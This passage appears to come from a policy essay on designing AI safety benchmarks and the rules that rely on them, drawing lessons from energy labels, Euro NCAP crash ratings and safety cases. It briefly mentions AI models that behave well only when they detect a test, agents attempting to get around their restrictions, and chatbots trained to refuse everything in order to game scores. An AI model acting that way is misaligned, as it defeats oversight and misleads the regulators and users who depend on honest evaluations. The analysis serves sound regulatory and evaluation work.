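All the designs so far try to improve the test itself. An outcome check instead uses evidence from outside the test, like the fuel meters in cars and the police records of crashes. For AI, such evidence could also reveal a model that behaves well only when tested, which a better hidden test might miss.

One method is to take a random sample of real conversations, remove personal details and score them by the same rules as the test. This works well for common failures. If one chatbot gives a harmful answer in 2 of every 1,000 conversations and another in 4, a sample of 10,000 from each would contain about 20 and 40 harmful answers, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. The developer has to provide the records but shouldn't choose the sample.

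Sampling is much weaker for rare harms. If 10,000 conversations contain no help with a nerve agent, a regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10 million, the regulator would need about 30 million conversations with no cases. An automatic grader would have to process them, and if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have to check 30,000 false alarms.

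Counting incidents has the same problem. Suppose chatbots with high scores each contribute to a serious incident once in 50 years on average, and those with low scores once in 25 years. A regulator watches ten chatbots from each group for two years. There is a 30% chance that neither group has an incident, and only about a 42% chance that the low scorers have more incidents than the high scorers. Even though the score in this example is a good guide to danger, the regulator usually couldn't tell that from the incident record.

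Counts of reported incidents can also be misleading, because a careful developer that looks for misuse will find and report more of it than one that doesn't. Regulators could instead count less serious events, such as successful jailbreaks by real users or attempts by an agent to get around its restrictions. These are common enough to compare, but they are also proxies, and a developer could lower the count by classifying fewer events as jailbreaks.

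### Secret tests and the right to object

Hidden questions create a fairness problem once a score decides whether a company can sell its product. A developer that fails needs to be able to find out why and challenge the marking, and buyers and the public need some way to know that the test is sound. Both are difficult if nobody outside the testing organisation can see the questions.

Developers can have good grounds for objecting, because a test can contain many faulty questions even after careful review, as SWE-bench Verified did. Experts also reviewed DualChem's questions, but outsiders can't tell whether the best models got a third of them wrong because the questions were hard or because some official answers are mistaken. MLCommons warns that AILuminate's results vary considerably, partly because AI models mark answers on matters of judgement.

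Computer security has long faced a similar conflict. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy learned how the system worked. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to calls for AI transparency. They accept that hiding a system's design can make an attack harder, but think it risky to rely mainly on secrecy, because it creates false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding faults.

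This suggests keeping as little of a safety test secret as possible. The tester could publish its definitions of harm, how it writes and selects questions, its marking rules and some examples, and hide only the questions currently in use. A test that would become worthless if developers learned its marking rules probably doesn't measure safety very well.

Security researchers report a flaw privately to the company and publish it after the company has had time to fix it, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. A tester could similarly publish old questions when it replaces them, so that outsiders could check them for errors and bias. They would find some mistakes too late to help a developer that had already lost a contract, so the tester also needs a faster appeals process.

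In an appeal, the developer could see the disputed questions and its own system's answers, and an independent reviewer could decide whether the marking was right. The tester would then have to retire the questions the developer had seen. If 20 developers a year each disputed a different 100 of AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts in a language, the tester would have to replace a sixth of those prompts every year. DualChem has only 600 questions, so six such appeals would use up the whole test.

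Some checks on a benchmark don't require showing its questions to developers. According to MLCommons, researchers from the UL Research Institutes, an American safety science organisation, worked with members of the AILuminate group on a "Benchmarks' Benchmark" that rates how reliable benchmarks are. A reviewer like this needs to be independent of both the tester and the developers, but AILuminate's working group has included people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

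Developers can use secrecy to protect themselves as well. MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia that qualified for an early AILuminate report but are missing from it, because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out. Because MLCommons names these systems, buyers at least know that a result is missing. MLCommons didn't name any of the models it tested for the draft version of its jailbreak benchmark. That is reasonable while a test is unproven, since a wrong score could hurt a company, but buyers couldn't use the results to avoid the weakest models.

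## Writing rules that depend on a number

Hiding a test's questions makes gaming harder, but how hard developers try to game it depends on what a higher score gets them. Whoever writes the rule decides that, along with how testers must report the score and when it stops counting. Energy labels and crash ratings offer decades of experience with these choices, though almost none of it concerns AI.

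### What one more point is worth

Suppose a government offers a €10 million contract for a chatbot and wants the payment to depend on the chatbot's refusal score. In the table, the pass mark is 95%. The graded scale pays €2.5 million for each grade reached, at 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and the sliding scale pays €0.5 million for every point above 80%. Under the review rule, expert reviewers examine any chatbot that scores below 95%. The review costs the developer €0.2 million, and the developer loses the contract only if the reviewers reject the chatbot.

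| Rule | Gain from 91% to 92% | Gain from 94% to 95% | Gain from 96% to 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 0 | €10 million | 0 |
| Graded scale | 0 | €2.5 million | 0 |
| Sliding scale | €0.5 million | €0.5 million | €0.5 million |
| Review, if the developer is sure to pass it | 0 | €0.2 million | 0 |
| Review, if the developer has an even chance | 0 | €5.2 million | 0 |

A graded scale makes each step smaller but puts more developers close to a step. A sliding scale has no steps, but it rewards developers for gaming an extra point at every level, and also for luck.

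Under the review rule, the developer of a sound product gains very little from an extra point. But a developer that might fail the review could also lose the contract, so the developers with the most to hide still have good reason to score above 95%. Reviewing some chatbots above 95% would weaken that reason. If the reviewers picked half of them at random, the gain in the last row would fall to €2.6 million.

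Developers can't control their scores exactly, so a pass mark also rewards some improvements above and below it. On a test of 400 requests, improving a chatbot's true refusal rate from 94% to 95% raises its chance of passing from about 24% to 56%, which is worth €3.2 million. Improving it from 97% to 98% is worth only about €0.1 million. With 4,000 requests, the improvement from 94% to 95% would be worth about €5 million. A more accurate test therefore gives developers just below the pass mark an even stronger incentive to reach it.

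A pass mark is still the easiest rule to administer, and companies know in advance what they have to do. A rule that triggers a review needs experts with enough time to carry it out. If 200 chatbots fall below the line and the reviewers can handle 20 a year, most will either be blocked while they wait or be approved without a proper review. Legislators can also drop the number altogether, as those in the US did in 2010 when they told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules.

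A rule can also refer to how a product ranks against others on the market instead of a fixed grade. Under EU law, national subsidies for energy-labelled appliances must go to the two highest classes that contain a significant number of products, or to classes above them. As manufacturers' products reach higher classes, the threshold for the subsidy rises without an amendment to the law. But eligibility, like AILuminate's grades for chatbots, depends only on how a product compares with its rivals.

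### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring offshore oil operators to write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, and the regulator judges the argument.

For a hospital chatbot, the main claim might be that staff can use it to look up drug doses without a serious risk that it will help somebody poison a patient. The developer could support this with smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

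- The chatbot refuses nearly all requests for help with poisoning. The evidence is a refusal score.
- The answers that get through add little to what a nurse could find in a reference book. The evidence is a review of those answers by pharmacists.
- The hospital would notice an attempt. The evidence is a drill in which testers make suspicious requests and staff try to find them in the records.

The refusal score supports only one of these claims, so a developer that games it still has to make the rest of the argument. The argument might still hold if the score fell from 95% to 93%. But if the hospital lets the chatbot order drugs, the argument fails even if the score stays the same, because none of the claims covers ordering drugs.

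The main objection to safety cases is that they are hard to compare and enforce. Two developers can argue from different claims and evidence, so a buyer can't rank their cases, and a regulator that wants to reject a case has to show which step is wrong. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, makes the same complaint about AI audits and proposes a certificate based on five scores from 0 to 100, covering risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. By default, a high-risk system would have to reach a minimum on all five. The certificate would expire and could be revoked.

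The proposal offers no evidence that this would work, and its formula has a flaw. It defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, then requires that score to be above a minimum. Taken literally, this rule makes a more dangerous system more likely to pass, though the intention is presumably the reverse.

Developers also write their own safety cases, and they write them to persuade. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

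Regulators can make safety cases easier to compare by fixing the claims that every developer must address and requiring the same test for some of them. Urs Gasser and colleagues, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommend a similar approach, which they call *procedural specification*. A regulator would specify who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence of harm, instead of a target number. Their example is American guidance on medical devices that use AI, which asks companies to submit a plan in advance for how the device will change and how they will check each change.

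### Reporting a failure rate

Whether a score decides a contract or supports one claim in a safety case, readers need to know how uncertain it is. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent requests for help with a nerve agent, and the chatbot refuses them all. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If the chatbot would give a harmful answer to a share p of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

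p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If a chatbot refuses all 300 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would refuse all 300 only about 5% of the time. One with a rate of 0.5% would do so 22% of the time, so 300 refusals are weak evidence against a rate of 0.5%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If they consist of only 30 different requests in ten wordings each, the bound could rise to about 9.5%. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so it doesn't cover requests in Welsh, a later version of the model, or a user who keeps pressing the chatbot for an hour.

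Even a low rate of harmful answers per request may be too high. If the true rate is 1%, someone who makes 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

A useful report might read: "In 300 independent single requests in English to version 2.1 in May, the chatbot gave no harmful answers. With 95% confidence, its failure rate under these conditions is below 1%." NIST recommends similar reporting in its January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmarks, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). Evaluators should state what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or only by proxy, how they will use the result, and how uncertain the result is.

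A rule can apply its limit to the upper bound instead of the observed rate. To show a failure rate below 1%, a developer would then need 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one. This gives developers a reason to run longer tests, whereas a limit on the observed rate lets a developer pass a small test by luck. Saparning calls for a similar rule for safety-critical uses. The drawback is that a good system can fail the test by chance. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. The rule also has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because a developer that can keep adding trials until the bound drops below 1% gets many chances to pass.

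### When the top grade fills up

Even a well-reported score can stop being useful as products improve. The EU's energy label grades appliances by efficiency, and manufacturers improved them so much that the scale had to add A+, A++ and A+++ above A. EUbusiness quotes the EU's energy commissioner as saying that over 90% of products had one of these three grades before the label changed in March 2021. Shoppers found it hard to see much difference between A++ and A+++, according to the European Commission's *The improved EU energy label* (2021).

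The EU then returned to a plain scale from A to G, starting with fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions. An appliance rated A+++ could become a B or an E without any change to the appliance. The old and new grades aren't comparable, because some of the calculations changed as well as the grade boundaries. For example, the old label for washing machines was based on a year's use, while the new one is based on 100 washes.

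The law behind the change, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017), also sets out when a label must be reviewed again. The Commission must review it if it expects the technology to improve further and estimates that either 30% of the units sold are in class A or 50% are in classes A and B together. A label with 28% of sales in A and 24% in B would meet the 50% condition. When the Commission introduces a new scale, it must set the classes so that it expects class A to be empty at first and most models to take at least ten years to reach it. If the technology is moving quickly, class B must start empty too.

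The forecast was badly wrong for washing machines. Within six years of the review, 90% of the registered models were in class A, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026). More than 40% had been in classes A and B when the new label appeared, so the scale was probably too easy from the start. Manufacturers may also have made very good progress, but we can't separate the two explanations using only the share in class A.

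The trigger is also hard to apply because it depends on sales, and manufacturers don't have to report sales figures. The EU's database counts each registered model once, however many units it sells. Anyone who writes a review trigger should also require companies to report the data it depends on.

Revision was also slow. The labels the EU revised in 2019 each took four to five years to revise, and by June 2026 it had revised only six of the 15 older ones. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified lasted about a year and a half from its release to OpenAI's withdrawal, so an AI benchmark could become useless long before a process like this replaced it.

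Tyre labels have been harder to update, because the EU has to pass a new law to change most of the label. The European Commission admits that the current label is out of date, and its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let the Commission update all of it without a new law.

There is some evidence that returning to A–G helped. The European Commission cites 2021 research suggesting that people were willing to pay more for top-rated fridges with the new label than with the old one. Showing both labels together had no such effect. But rescaling doesn't make the grades accurate, and most manufacturers grade their own products. When national authorities tested 265 products in laboratories, 43% had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance. The authorities had picked products they suspected, so the figure for all products is probably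 lower.

### Stars that get harder to earn

Euro NCAP crash-tests new cars in Europe and gives them up to five stars. It keeps the scale but changes what a car must do to earn each star. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, Euro NCAP no longer tests for electronic stability control, which has been compulsory in new cars since 2014.

Euro NCAP (2025) announced its largest revision since 2009, for 2026. Testers now score four stages separately: safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people in a crash, and helping rescuers afterwards. Each stage has a minimum score, and these minimums determine the star rating. Testers also drive on real roads to check whether the cars detect speed limits correctly and whether their warnings annoy drivers. The programme will change its tests every three years, and its Australasian counterpart, ANCAP, has set matching rules for 2026 to 2028.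 Manufacturers therefore know how long the current rules will last.

The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the first two cars tested under the new rules, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars. The top rating is therefore achievable, but two cars are too few to show how quickly five-star ratings will become common.

Studies of real crashes support the star ratings fairly well. Tingvall (2002) found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating, counting severe and fatal injuries. There was no significant difference for minor injuries, and the pattern did not necessarily hold for individual models. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, used Swedish police reports of about 200,000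 two-car crashes. The risk of fatal injury was 40% lower (plus or minus 16 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of permanent impairment was 42% lower.

A smaller British analysis of 1,259 people in crashes between 1996 and 2008 found no statistically significant link between the ratings and deaths or severe injuries. But its estimates were very imprecise. In one comparison, drivers of cars with a worse rating for head injuries could have had anywhere from 80% lower to 70% higher odds of a severe injury than drivers of the best-rated cars. The analysis mainly shows that checking a rating takes data from many crashes, rather than contradicting the Swedish result.

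These studies suggest that a rating can keep tracking real harm for years while manufacturers design cars to score well on it. They don't show how much the regular revisions contributed, because none of them compares a rating that changes with one that stays fixed.

### Planning for a measure to fail

Gasser and colleagues think that every AI safety metric will eventually fail under pressure, and that oversight bodies should plan for it. Besides sunset clauses, which make a test lapse unless somebody shows that it still works, they want several measures that limit each other, with no combined score. They also want a permanent check on the metrics themselves, with independent reviews and evaluators who have different incentives. Reviewers would look for these warning signs:

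- Scores suddenly reach the top of the scale.
- The best systems' scores bunch closely together.
- Scores improve but results in real use don't.
- Test material turns up in training data.

When a metric fails, they want the reviewers to look for a better one and also to ask why anyone thought the first was adequate. OpenAI's move from one flawed coding benchmark to another suggests why that question matters.

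The essay argues from general principles and a few examples, and doesn't test whether its proposals work. The claim that every metric fails is also too strong, since the crash ratings have held up reasonably well, though with regular revision. One of the warning signs, scores at the top of the scale, may mean that the products have become good rather than that the test is faulty. Comparing scores with results in real use could settle the question, but AI regulators mostly lack the data.

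A sunset clause also has to specify what happens when a test lapses and nothing has replaced it. If the requirement to have a score disappears, developers gain by delaying the replacement. If nobody can sell a product without a valid score, the regulator's delays shut companies out of the market. Sending new products to expert review until a replacement is ready would avoid both problems, provided there are enough reviewers.

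Frequent revision makes results harder to compare and gives companies less time to recover what they spent on meeting the old version. Manheim lists simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption among the qualities of a good metric, and warns that they conflict. Changing the test without warning may catch developers that prepared for the old one, but it also seems unfair to those that followed the rules.

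Testers can replace a test's questions often, because new questions of the same kind and difficulty don't change what the score means. But changes to the pass mark or the subject of the test should follow a published timetable, except in emergencies such as a leak. Testing some products under both the old and new versions would let experts link old results to new ones. Companies may also need time to adjust. The European Commission proposes letting shops sell appliances with the old label for 12 months after a rescaling, instead of making them replace it within 14 working days.

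### A specimen rule

The table shows a possible rule for a published score that measures resistance to misuse. The score is the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers in a harmful way, so a lower score is better.

| Part | Specimen | Rests on evidence | Rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To select chatbots for expert review before public release. It does not rank products or cover agents. | People use scores for things they don't measure | Which products to cover |
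| Tester | A laboratory that the regulator assigns and pays from a charge on all developers | Issuers that chose their own rating agency got generous ratings | That this arrangement would work for AI |
| Hidden material | 1,000 unpublished requests, each written separately, which the tester publishes after replacing them | Models learn public test answers | How often to replace them |
| Result | "3 harmful answers in 1,000 (0.3%), with a 95% upper bound of 0.8%", next to the share of harmless requests refused | The statistics, if trials are independent; models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones | What counts as a harmful answer |
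| Review trigger | An upper bound above 1%, plus a random fifth of the other chatbots | Developers respond to thresholds | The 1% and the fifth |
| Expiry | The result lapses after 12 months, or when the model or its tools change. The test lapses after two years unless independent reviewers renew it. | Benchmarks can become unreliable within two years | The exact periods |
| Withdrawal | The regulator withdraws a result if requests leak, if the developer submitted a different model, or if sampled real conversations show a clearly higher failure rate | Products can do much worse in use than in a test | How large a difference counts |

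In a test of 1,000 requests, five or more harmful answers push the upper bound above 1% and trigger a review. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.2% would face an unnecessary review about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would avoid review about 3% of the time. Both errors are tolerable because the only consequence is a review. If five harmful answers led to a ban, the rule could be unfair to the developer of the chatbot with the 0.2% rate.

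The 1% limit has no more scientific basis than the one-in-a-million cancer risk did. A regulator could choose 1% because that limit selects a number of chatbots its reviewers can handle, which is a respectable reason as long as the regulator publishes it.

Before adopting a rule like this, a regulator should try to find ways around it, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". A developer could train its chatbot to refuse everything, which is why the specimen also reports refusals of harmless requests. The developer could make the chatbot behave better when it detects a test, and only the comparison with real conversations is likely to reveal this. It could also sell the product as an agent, which the rule doesn't cover, so agents need their own rule.

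Sales staff may also present a chatbot that avoided review as one that passed a government safety test. The regulator can forbid that claim and publish such results as "not selected for review".
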